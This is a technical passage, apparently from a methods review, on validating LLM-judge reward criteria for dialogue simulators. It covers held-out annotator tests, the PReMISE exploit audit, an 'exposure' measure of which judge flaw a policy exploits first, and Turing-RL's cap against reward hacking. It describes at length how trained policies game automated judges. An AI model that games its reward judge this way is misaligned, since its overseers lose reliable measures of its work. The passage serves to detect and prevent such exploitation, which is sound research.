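Comparing replies within conversations slightly increases the number of replies needed, because subtracting each conversation's average removes one independent value per conversation. With eight replies per conversation, a developer would need about 67 conversations, or 536 replies, to match the precision of 470 independent replies.

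Three people can rate 470 replies on two criteria in less than 24 hours of combined work, assuming each of the 2,820 ratings takes 30 seconds. A smaller sample gives a much less precise estimate of the correlation. With 100 replies, an observed correlation of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.43 for 470 replies.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the comparison with a held-out rater into a formal test of whether a judge can replace human annotators. They argue that correlations and similar measures can't settle this, because no established level counts as sufficient. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

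1. Hold out one annotator. On each item, measure how far the judge's score is from the remaining annotators' scores, and how far the held-out annotator's score is from them.
2. Count the share of items on which the judge is at least as close as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
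4. Repeat for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The choice of ε can decide the result. Suppose that over 100 replies the judge is closer on 35, one of three annotators is closer on 30, and they tie on 35. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.70 and the annotator's is 0.65. With ε = 0.15, the judge wins against this annotator (p = 0.008). With ε = 0.1, the p-value is 0.033, and the judge does not win after the correction for three annotators.

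The results support testing each criterion separately. Six models rated ten aspects of the emotional support given to queer teenagers. All six passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. According to Calderon and colleagues, the aspects that models failed often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. In ratings of skin lesions, every model that could process images passed on color but struggled with shape.

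However, the test compares distances on the scale, which is slightly different from what training needs. A judge that scores every reply two points too low would fail, even though GRPO cancels a constant offset. A judge that gives nearly every reply the most common score can do well, even though its scores would give the policy almost no training signal. On SummEval, Mistral-7B's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ratings, but they were at least as close as a held-out expert's on 62% of items. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.54 but were at least as close on only 48%. Neither judge passed the test. Calderon and colleagues attribute this reversal partly to the uneven spread of the ratings. A developer should therefore also require a good within-conversation correlation.

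The test also requires the same annotators to rate every item, but Omar and colleagues removed that requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether alpha falls by more than a tenth of the human disagreement. If people reach an alpha of 0.4, their disagreement is 0.6 and alpha can fall by up to 0.06, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay reliably above 0.34. In simulations with 100 items, this test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

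On 20 real datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). They passed in 95 (47%) when each judge could use the best of up to five prompting methods. Part of that increase may come from having more chances to pass, so a developer who tries several prompts should retest the best one on new replies. Judges can also fail where people agree strongly. On a dataset about loneliness, people reached an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with a judge lowered it to 0.61 at best, and no judge passed.

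A judge can pass this test while ignoring a minority of the panel. In simulations with two groups of raters who followed different standards, a judge that matched the larger group usually passed. If some raters on a panel judge intentionality strictly and others leniently, Omar and colleagues would advise running the test within each group.

### Step 4: Add replies that could fool the judge

Ordinary replies rarely contain the tricks that a policy learns in training, so a judge can pass step 3 and still be easy to exploit. The panel and the judge should also score two kinds of difficult reply. Some should come from policies already trained on a judge's scores, such as the long, repetitive and overly polite replies that Gandhi and colleagues collected. Others should fit the wording of the definition but not what it is meant to measure. An invented example for intentionality is "I'm only asking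 this to take your mind off her, but do you like pets?" The reply states the right purpose, but no one trying to distract a friend would say it.

These replies need a separate analysis, because mixing them with ordinary ones changes the spread of quality in the sample, which can raise the correlation even if the judge has a serious bias. The analysis should measure how far these replies score above ordinary replies to the same conversation, both with the judge and with the panel. If the margin is much larger with the judge, training would reward the trick, even if the overall correlation is high.

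Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, built this kind of check into a four-part audit of rubrics:

- **Structural adequacy.** Three models check whether each criterion measures one thing, doesn't contradict itself, depends only on evidence the judge can see, is concrete enough to apply, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** The researchers measure agreement between three judges, how often one judge's verdict changes over five runs, and how stable the scores are when they paraphrase the criterion.
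- **Preference fit.** They measure how many prompts the criteria apply to, how much the criteria overlap, and how well a judge using them predicts which of two responses people preferred.
- **Adversarial robustness.** For each criterion, one model writes 500 responses meant to score well while violating its intent. An attack succeeds if the judge gives at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which doesn't see the score, confirms the violation.

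Roy and colleagues used four collections of human preferences to audit their own generated rubrics and rubrics from five existing methods (AgentEval, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule, CritiQ and Inverse CAI). No source of rubrics did best on all four parts of the audit.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Verdicts that changed between runs | Successful exploits | Accuracy in predicting preferences |
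|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, repaired with a limit on lost agreement | 0.519 | 27.4% | 36.0% | 64.9% |
| PReMISE, repaired without that limit | 0.488 | 31.3% | 29.9% | 64.8% |

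Agreement between judges is a very weak indicator of how easily a policy could exploit a rubric. On one collection, the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics both had an agreement (alpha) of about 0.81, but 30% of attacks succeeded against the first and 69% against the second. Auto-Rubric had the fewest successful exploits of the existing methods and also the lowest agreement. Its criteria were very narrow, though, and applied to only 3% of prompts on average in the one collection where Roy and colleagues measured this.

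For the repair in the table, Roy and colleagues gave a model examples of the judge's mistakes and had it edit the criterion using a fixed list of methods, such as splitting a criterion in two, replacing an abstract quality with observable behavior, listing features that earn no credit, and capping the score when a reply fails the main requirement. They kept an edit only if it reduced successful exploits on held-out data without lowering reliability there. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.4% to 36.0% and barely changed alpha, but 36% is still a lot for a reward that a policy will probe thousands of times.

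The exploit rates are approximate because a model confirmed the violations. Out of 42 high-scoring responses, the model flagged 22 as exploits. A majority of three human annotators agreed with 16 of those flags and found three exploits the model had missed. Roy and colleagues did not test the repaired rubrics as training rewards, leaving that to future work.

Their data also show why a control without the rubric is useful. A second repair removed criteria that didn't favor the responses people preferred, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But judges with no rubric did just as well, averaging 68.7% against 68.5% with the repaired rubric over the five combinations of judge and prompt in which the judges without a rubric gave usable answers. A developer can run the same control on a dialogue criterion by having the judge rate the replies for general quality, without the definition. If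 those scores match the panel's intentionality ratings as well as the scores given with the definition do, the definition isn't adding anything.

### Which flaw a policy will exploit first

A list of a judge's weaknesses doesn't show which of them matter, since a policy can only learn a trick that it sometimes produces. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two factors in a measure they call exposure:

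exposure = replies per training step × policy's rate of producing the flaw × judge's rate of accepting it

This is the number of rewards the flaw can be expected to earn per step at the start of training. With 256 replies per step, as in their experiments, three invented flaws would compare like this:

| Flaw | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% of the time | 30% of the time | 3.1 |
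| B | 2% of the time | 70% of the time | 3.6 |
| C | 0.3% of the time | 95% of the time | 0.7 |

The policy should exploit B first, although it produces A more often and the judge accepts C more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers. They studied 14 types of answer that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges accept as correct. In 12 of 36 GRPO runs with seven judges, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge. The flaw it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in only 6 runs, and the policy's production rate alone in 2. In five of the 12 runs, the first flaw had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate, like B in the table. The judge's general accuracy did not predict which flaws a policy would exploit.

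All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When fewer replies in a group earn a reward, GRPO gives each rewarded reply a larger advantage. In the first 10 steps, judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much effect on a hard problem as on an easy one.

However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws, because their 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never produced such answers by itself (19 times in 174,760). The three runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation. In most runs, they replaced about a quarter of the examples in a preliminary fine-tuning stage with worthless answers. In six later runs, they planted only two flaws, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again identified the first one every time.

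Exposure also predicts only the beginning of the process. In three of those six runs, the policy later switched from the first flaw to a second one that the judge accepted more often. Removing a flaw may not help much. When the researchers blocked the flaw that had dominated two earlier runs, the policy found another within 10 or 20 steps of when it had found the blocked one in those runs.

Exploitation may start more easily in dialogue because models already tend to pad their replies and be excessively polite. Judges also usually give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting a reply. A developer could adapt the measure by sampling a few thousand replies from the starting policy, finding how often each suspect feature appears, and multiplying that frequency by how much the judge overrates replies with the feature relative to the panel. Nobody has tested whether this version predicts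 anything, but it would at least help a developer decide which bias to fix first.

### Step 5: Run a short optimization and have people rate the result

The form of optimization that takes the least compute is best-of-K selection, which involves no training. The untrained policy writes 32 replies to each conversation, the judge picks the best of the first K, and people rate the picks as K grows from 1 to 32. As K grows, the judge has more good replies to choose from, but also more bad replies that it mistakenly scores highly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used curves of response quality against K to test reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. On one coding benchmark, many of the reward models picked worse responses at higher values of K.

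Comparing the judge's top picks with random replies takes few ratings. Suppose the judge's scores have a within-conversation correlation of 0.35 with human ratings. If scores and quality are normally distributed, the reply it picks from 32 should be rated about 0.72 standard deviations above a random one. About 30 conversations give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. If people still don't prefer the judge's picks after 100 conversations, the replies it scores highest are worse than the overall correlation suggests, and training on its scores would be a mistake.

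Picking from samples can't reliably reveal tricks that the starting policy rarely produces. A flaw that occurs in one reply in a thousand will appear among the 32 candidates for only about 3% of conversations. The developer should therefore also do a short training run afterward, with the planned reward and settings. People should then compare the new policy's replies with the starting policy's and the real ones, without knowing which is which. They should rate the replies on the criterion and also give an overall preference, because Mahmoud and colleagues' policies satisfied their rubrics while getting worse in other respects.

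| Judge's score | Panel's rating of the criterion | Panel's overall preference | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The criterion is working so far |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The criterion leaves out something people care about |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Any | The policy is exploiting the judge |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | No change | The scores are too noisy, or too similar within groups |

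An experiment by Frick and colleagues gives a good reason to validate a criterion before training on it. They trained language models with different reward models and had the public compare the language models' responses. Among the top reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, tended to produce language models that people preferred less.

A short run can still end before the policy starts to exploit a bias, since some of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted took hundreds of steps to exploit.

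### Step 6: Repeat the ratings during training

People therefore have to keep rating replies until training ends. At regular intervals, the panel should compare the current policy's replies with the starting policy's for the same conversations. Rechecking only the correlation between judge scores and human ratings isn't enough, because it can recover once every reply has the same fault.

Ten ratings at each checkpoint would have exposed the collapse of Gandhi and colleagues' policy. Before training, the policy won 36.5% of its comparisons with real replies. If it had kept that win rate, it would have had about a 1% chance of losing ten in a row, ignoring ties. Smaller declines take more comparisons to detect, about 200 for a fall from 50% to 40% in the win rate against the starting policy.

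The panel should rate some of the replies whose judge scores have risen most, because exploits are likely to be among them. The developer should tally these ratings separately, since including them would make the policy look worse than it is. The panel should also rerate a few old replies each time to check whether its standards have drifted. The developer should choose a stopping rule before training starts, because it is tempting to explain away bad ratings when the reward is rising.

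If the ratings fall, the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy, add the bad replies to the set from step 4, and revise the criterion or the judge. The developer then has to repeat the comparison with the panel for the revised version.

### Whether a fixed threshold is defensible

A pass mark, such as a correlation of 0.5, is easy to report, and a developer who commits to it in advance can't lower the standard for a favorite criterion.

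With small samples, though, the decision depends partly on chance. In a sample of 50, a criterion whose true correlation is 0.4 will measure above 0.5 about one time in five, and one whose true correlation is 0.6 will measure below 0.5 about one time in six. To be reasonably sure that the true correlation is above 0.5, a developer would have to observe about 0.68 in a sample of that size.

More data would not fix every problem with a fixed threshold for agreement between the judge and human raters. A threshold of 0.5 would reject every possible judge if a noisy panel capped agreement at 0.45, and it would accept a judge far worse than an ordinary rater if raters correlated with one another at 0.8.

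Other fixed numbers have similar limits. Omar and colleagues recommend a minimum human agreement of 0.2, which is easier to defend because they derived it from the point at which a random judge starts to pass their particular test. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, but that figure depends on their model, batch size and training length.

A threshold is more defensible as a reason to reject a criterion than as a reason to accept one. If the interval for the within-conversation correlation includes zero even with several hundred replies, the developer has no good evidence that the judge can rank replies and can reject the criterion. Accepting a criterion requires that the judge do about as well as a held-out rater and that people prefer the replies a short optimization produces. By that standard, a correlation of 0.34 might have been good enough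 for intentionality, while 0.5 was not enough for the two criteria that Gandhi and colleagues kept.

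## Ways to rewrite or replace the two criteria

A developer whose intentionality or style criterion fails validation has at least five alternatives, and they solve different problems.

| Alternative | What training rewards | Problem it may solve |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no checks | Passing observable checks | Raters or judges read the definition in different ways |
| Fitted scores | A high predicted human rating, based on the judge's answers | The judge's answers are informative but don't match people's ratings |
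| Separate states | Matching the speaker's goal, stance, emotion and so on | One score mixes several qualities |
| Authorship | Passing for the real speaker | Good replies often differ from the reference response |
| Likelihood | Giving real replies a high probability | No available judge is good enough |

### Splitting a criterion into yes-or-no checks

A check should ask about something that raters can point to in the conversation. The two criteria could become:

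| Criterion | Possible checks | What the checks no longer measure |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | Does the reply ask a question if the real line does? Does it respond to the same remark? Does it change the subject if the real line does? | Why the speaker said it |
| Stylistic alignment | Is the reply between half and twice the length of the speaker's average turn? Does it use sentence fragments if the speaker does? Is it free of apologies and thanks that the speaker wouldn't offer? | Humor, rhythm, word choice and how the speaker's habits fit together |

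In the lost cat example, the real line asks a question, responds to the friend's hope that the cat will return, and changes the subject to other pets. The invented reply "I hope so too. Have you tried the animal shelter?" passes two of the three intentionality checks, while "Come on, let's get some lunch" passes only one. But if the speaker wanted to take the friend's mind off the loss, the second reply is better. Raters can agree on these checks because they no longer have to decide what the speaker wanted, but the criterion was meant to measure whether a reply serves that intention.

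Rewriting the style criterion loses less than rewriting intentionality, because some features of style can be counted. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), people and judges rated explanations of software failures. The judges matched the human labels 74% to 88% of the time on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, but only about 58% of the time on brevity. The human raters were never unanimous about brevity. A program should check length instead, because a word count doesn't depend on a rater's opinion of what is brief.

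Some studies outside everyday conversation found that checks improved judges' agreement with people. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a judge chose the better of two answers to requests from a company's staff. When the judge first graded the answers against pass-or-fail criteria, its kappa with experts on content generation rose from 0.49 to 0.79.

In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which studied medical students' practice interviews, human raters hardly agreed on naturalness, fluency and coherence. Intraclass correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, although the raters scored only 12 dialogues. On a clinical checklist, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.82 with human scores in interviews that involved only a patient. The correlation was only 0.33 over all 67 interviews, which included those where students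 also had to interpret documents, so a checklist doesn't guarantee good agreement.

Fewer scoring levels can also make agreement look better than it is. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), judges' agreement with people on research reports was about 20 percentage points higher with two levels than with three. The measure was macro-F1, which averages accuracy over the levels. If the levels were equally common, random answers would score 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three, so much of the gain could come from having fewer levels. Coarse scores also produce ties. Three checks allow only four totals, so many of the 16 replies in a GRPO group would get the same reward.

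Agreement between judges is again a poor substitute for agreement with people. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) replaced general ratings of biomedical answers with a fixed checklist for each question. The correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but the paper left the comparison with human experts for future work.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests whether clarifying criteria improves judges' agreement with each other and with people. Han and Kim split existing rubrics into smaller criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the ones five judges disagreed on most. On the SummEval summaries, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges rose by 0.069, while their agreement with experts changed by −0.007 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the USR Topical-Chat dialogues, the judges' correlation with people rose by 0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023).

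Clarifying the contested criteria made the judges interpret them more alike, but not more like people. The editing model had no access to human ratings, so it could not learn which interpretation people used. Han and Kim's judges also gave one overall score per quality after reading the list, so the study doesn't show the effect of adding up separate yes-or-no answers. With either scoring method, a rewritten criterion needs a new comparison with the panel and a new audit.

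### Fitting the judge's scores to human ratings

A developer can also leave the judge's questions alone and learn how its answers relate to people's ratings. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-RUBRIC*, did this for conversations between users and a technical-support assistant:

1. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation. Eight covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of sources, and one asked how satisfied the user would be, from 1 to 4. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every possible answer.
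2. A small neural network took all these probabilities and predicted how a particular person would answer. Each layer used weights of the form W + Wᵃ, where W is shared by all raters and Wᵃ is specific to rater a.
3. The predicted score was the average of the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If the network gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 to the scores 1 to 4, the prediction is 2.9.

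Twenty-four professional annotators produced the training data, which were 741 evaluations of synthetic conversations. For the final test, 13 of the annotators had a total of 223 real conversations with the assistant, and each rated their own.

| Prediction based on | Correlation with users' satisfaction ratings |
|---|---|
| The judge's satisfaction answer, not fitted | 0.143 |
| The judge's satisfaction answer, fitted to each rater | 0.211 |
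| All nine answers, fitted to raters in general | 0.198 |
| All nine answers, fitted to each rater | 0.350 |
| All nine answers, plus the rater's own answers to the other eight questions | 0.717 |

Fitting more than doubled the correlation, but only to about the level at which Gandhi and colleagues dropped intentionality and style. The last row needs a person to answer eight questions about every conversation, so it isn't a usable method, but it shows that the network could predict satisfaction well from good answers to the other questions. Most of the remaining error therefore came from the judge's answers, and a newer judge than GPT-3.5 might give better ones. But fitting won't help if a judge can't recognize a speaker's purpose at all.

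Some of this improvement might also disappear in training. Each real conversation had only one rater, so a network that learns which raters are harsh can raise the overall correlation without getting better at telling good conversations from bad ones. In GRPO, a rater's general harshness cancels out if the reward predicts the same rater's score for every reply in the group. Fitting therefore helps training only if it changes how the replies score relative to one another, for instance by learning that people mark down replies the judge calls repetitive.

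Fitting the network to individual raters would be most useful for intentionality if some panel members interpret it strictly and others leniently. The network could learn both interpretations, and the developer could then reward either one or average the predictions. Hashemi and colleagues did not train a dialogue model on their scores, and they warn that the predictions may become unreliable once people or models write text to score well.

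### Scoring the speaker's states separately

A single intentionality score doesn't show whether a policy misread the speaker's aim, opinion or mood. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate these in *HUMANLM*. They trained Qwen3-8B to simulate particular people's replies and to describe six "states" behind a reply.

| State | Example from the researchers' instructions |
|---|---|
| Belief | "people don't change unless they're forced to" |
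| Goal | "offer support to ..." |
| Value | "fairness matters more than efficiency" |
| Stance | "somewhat disagrees with a carbon tax" |
| Emotion | "Mild irritation about government's actions" |
| Communication | "blunt, states conclusions with little explanation" |

During training, the model sometimes writes a description of one state and sometimes writes a full reply. A judge, GPT-5 mini, picks out one to three key points in the real reply and scores how well the model's text matches each of them. The average match is the coverage, C, and the judge subtracts a penalty, P, for unsupported or conflicting material:

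score = max(0, C − P)

Suppose the judge finds two goals in the real line about the cat, to express hope and to ask about another pet. If the model writes "comfort the friend about the cat", the judge might give it 0.8 for the first point and 0 for the second. The coverage is then 0.4, and a penalty of 0.1 leaves a score of 0.3. (These figures are invented.)

The judge scores all four of the model's descriptions side by side. When it scored them one at a time, it could give full marks both to "direct, without explanation" and to a more accurate description that mentioned mocking politicians with sarcasm, and GRPO can't learn to prefer the more accurate one when their scores are tied.

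The goal state is the closest to intentionality. Because the model generates the goal explicitly, the judge no longer has to infer why someone would give the generated reply, though it still has to infer the real speaker's goal. A model could also generate the right goal and then a reply that doesn't pursue it, so the separate score for full replies is still needed. None of the states replaces stylistic alignment. The "communication" state covers choices such as being direct or giving evidence, which Wu and colleagues distinguish from surface wording.

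On their benchmark of six collections, including news comments, book reviews and emails, the model averaged 13.2 out of 100 for matching real replies. A version trained only on the score for full replies averaged 10.4. The model's lead over the best alternative was smallest in conversations with AI assistants, the collection closest to everyday dialogue, where it scored 6.1 and the alternative 5.8.

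In a separate study, 111 people replied to a Reddit post about a personal conflict and then compared three simulated replies with their own. They rated the HumanLM reply most similar in 41.4% of cases, the reply from Qwen3-8B with reasoning but no further training in 30.6%, and the reply from the version trained only on full replies in 27.9%. Training on the overall score alone therefore brought no visible benefit, but adding the state scores did.

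The evidence is moderately strong. Three equally good models would each win about a third of the time, and HumanLM's 46 wins out of 111 are not quite significantly more than that. Paired tests on the similarity ratings use more of the data and favor HumanLM over both alternatives (p = 0.028 and p = 0.003), though the tests were one-sided. The paper also gives two different figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of participants who found HumanLM's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own.

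Wu and colleagues don't report how well people agree on any of the six states, or how well the judge's state scores match human scores. They checked their evaluation judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, against Gemini 3 Pro on one collection. Both ranked the models in the same order, but this check can't detect mistakes that the two judges share.

They did collect the data needed for a much better check. Before seeing the simulated replies, participants described their own goal, stance, emotion, belief, value and communication style in at least ten words each. A researcher could ask judges and other people to infer these states from a participant's own reply, then compare both sets of answers with what the participant reported. People don't always know or admit their motives, but their reports would still be more direct evidence of their purpose than a panel's guess.

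### Asking who wrote the reply

The three alternatives above still compare a reply with a description or a list. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang et al.) instead has the judge pick which of two replies the real person wrote. Its method, Turing-RL, trains a simulator to write replies that the judge can't tell from the real ones.

The judge, a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, sees the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and the two replies in random order. It scores each reply from 0 to 1 on three points: whether it responds to a sensible part of the conversation, whether its goal is plausible for this person, and whether its style fits. It then subtracts penalties for faults such as copying earlier messages or sounding like a chatbot. The difference between the totals gives a rating, s, from 1 (the real reply is definitely the human one) to 7 (the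 generated reply is). The reward is:

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

In one training example, a user asked an assistant where rain comes from. The assistant explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The user then asked "is it safe to drink the rain", but the simulator produced "What is the water cycle?"

| | Real reply | Generated reply |
|---|---|---|
| Responds to the conversation | 0.9 | 1.0 |
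| Plausible goal | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Style | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.8 | 2.0 |

A difference of 0.8 gives a rating of 3 and a reward of 0.33. The result depended on the style scores, because this user typed in lowercase and often left out question marks. Without the style scores, the totals would be 1.8 and 1.7, close enough for a rating of 4 ("cannot tell") and a reward of 0.5.

This approach handles two problems with the original criteria. The judge can assess style against many of the person's earlier messages instead of a single line, and it accepts any goal the person might plausibly have had, even if the real reply had a different one. But the method needs a record of each speaker, and DailyDialog's anonymous characters don't have one.

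The cap at 5 exists because a reply shouldn't seem much more human than a real person's. Wang and colleagues saw replies rated that way in early experiments and treated this as reward hacking. With the cap, ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the policy gains nothing by going beyond 5. It can still gain by moving from 4 to 5, where its reply seems slightly more like the real person than the person's own reply does. A cap at 4 would remove that incentive too.

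To test the result, 360 people read a user's earlier messages and guessed which of two replies the user had written. The table shows how often they picked the simulator's reply. All three simulators began with supervised fine-tuning on real replies, and two were then trained further with a reward.

| Training | Conversations with AI assistants | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.49 | 0.41 |
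| Fine-tuning, then a judge's similarity score | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

In conversations with assistants, Turing-RL's advantage over the similarity reward was statistically significant (p = 0.022). On Reddit, there was no detectable difference (p = 0.61).

A perfect simulator would score 0.50 on this test, because people couldn't tell its replies from the user's and would pick them half the time. A higher score is therefore not always better. Turing-RL scored 0.57 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.62), which means its replies matched people's idea of the user better than the user's own replies did. That makes them convincing, but it doesn't show that Turing-RL imitates people more accurately than the similarity reward, which scored 0.50. Convincing replies are also useful for impersonating someone, a risk that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

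### Human agreement when the right answer is known

Validating intentionality and style scores relies on a panel of people because nobody knows the right score. When a judge assesses authorship instead, the researchers know which reply is real, so they can measure how often the judge is right without asking whether people agree with it.

Wang and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used only for evaluation, with the majority vote of about six people on 50 users from each collection. Claude identified the real reply more often than people did, except with Turing-RL's replies in conversations with assistants, where the two did about equally well. The comparison somewhat favors Claude because the researchers left out the cases it rated "cannot tell", while people always had to choose.

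When a judge is more accurate than people, its agreement with them says little about its quality. If a person is right with probability p and a judge with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Suppose people are right 60% of the time. A judge that is also right 60% of the time agrees with a person on 52% of cases, and a judge that is right 80% of the time agrees on 56%. A developer who selected judges by how often they agree with people would see little difference between the two. If people are only guessing, every judge agrees with them half the time.

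Known authorship also helps when a panel is split. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that human consensus varied widely from item to item, so it measures judges separately on items with high, partial and low consensus. The panel's average is a weak standard for intentionality on a low-consensus item, but an authorship test still has a right answer for that item.

But GRPO compares generated replies with one another in training, which is a somewhat different task from picking out real replies. Knowing who wrote each reply doesn't settle which of two generated replies is more like the speaker. A judge could also pick out real replies accurately for reasons that have little to do with the speaker. Turing-RL instructs its judge to look for chatbot habits such as numbered plans and too many dashes, and a policy could learn to avoid those while still misreading the speaker's purpose.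 People therefore still have to judge the trained policy's replies, even if they are worse than the judge at spotting real ones.

### Training on real replies without a judge

A developer can also drop the judge and train the model to give real replies a higher probability. Gandhi and colleagues found that this worked much better than judge rewards, and their judge-trained policies never won a comparison. Wang and colleagues got a weaker result when they adapted the version of this method with reasoning, but the two studies differ too much for their results to contradict each other.

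| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Scripted, with anonymous speakers | Real users with earlier messages |
| Starting model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on real replies |
| What likelihood training changes | The reasoning and the real reply's probability after it | The reasoning only |
| Evidence on the result | Human comparisons and log-probability | A judge's scores |

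The third row may matter most. Wang and colleagues dropped the objective's fine-tuning term because training Qwen3-8B was more stable without it. Their model had already learned from real replies in an earlier stage, but without the term it could improve only by choosing better reasoning. This version scored below both judge-based rewards, so they left it out of the human test. Nobody has yet run a human comparison of the full objective and Turing-RL.

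In the human test, adding either judge reward to ordinary fine-tuning raised the figure on Reddit from 0.41 to at least 0.50. However, the fine-tuned model was trained on only 4,264 Reddit examples, and the reward stage used another 4,737. It would be fairer to compare against a model fine-tuned on both sets.

The similarity reward's results also show that judge rewards can work better than they did for Gandhi and colleagues. Wang and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model and penalized replies that were much longer or shorter than the real reply. Either choice could have prevented the long monologues, though Wang and colleagues didn't isolate their effects.

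Likelihood training seems better suited to style than to purpose. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 130,000 real conversations between users and ChatGPT. They compared the generated text with real users' messages on ten measures of vocabulary, syntax and information content, where 1 is a perfect match. The fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.86, while a model of the same size that was only instructed to act like a user scored 0.51. These scores are averages over many users, so they don't show that the model captured any individual's style.

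Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models imitated people's tone well but often wrote too much and took the opposite opinion. Fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's average judge score for matching real replies from 9.5 to 6.5. Part of that drop may be unfair, because scoring against a single real reply can penalize a faithful simulator.

Naous and colleagues also combined likelihood training with explicit states. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote notes on what each user probably thought of the assistant's last answer, and the simulator learned to write such notes before each message. This made real messages easier to predict. For the largest model, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between) fell from 3.30 to 3.11. But the simulator's F1 score for complaining when real users complained dropped slightly, from 73.8 to 69.9. The notes are also Gemini's guesses about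 what users thought, so its mistakes would enter the training data instead of the reward.

Likelihood also has a weakness, because it gives no direct credit for a different wording with the same purpose. If the real line is "Do you think you'll ever get another pet?", training raises the probability of those words, and "Would you have another cat?" becomes more probable only if the model has learned that the two are related. Other speakers will have supplied many of the alternatives if there are enough real conversations, but a model given only a few lines from one speaker has little to learn from. A human rater given the same lines would have the same problem.
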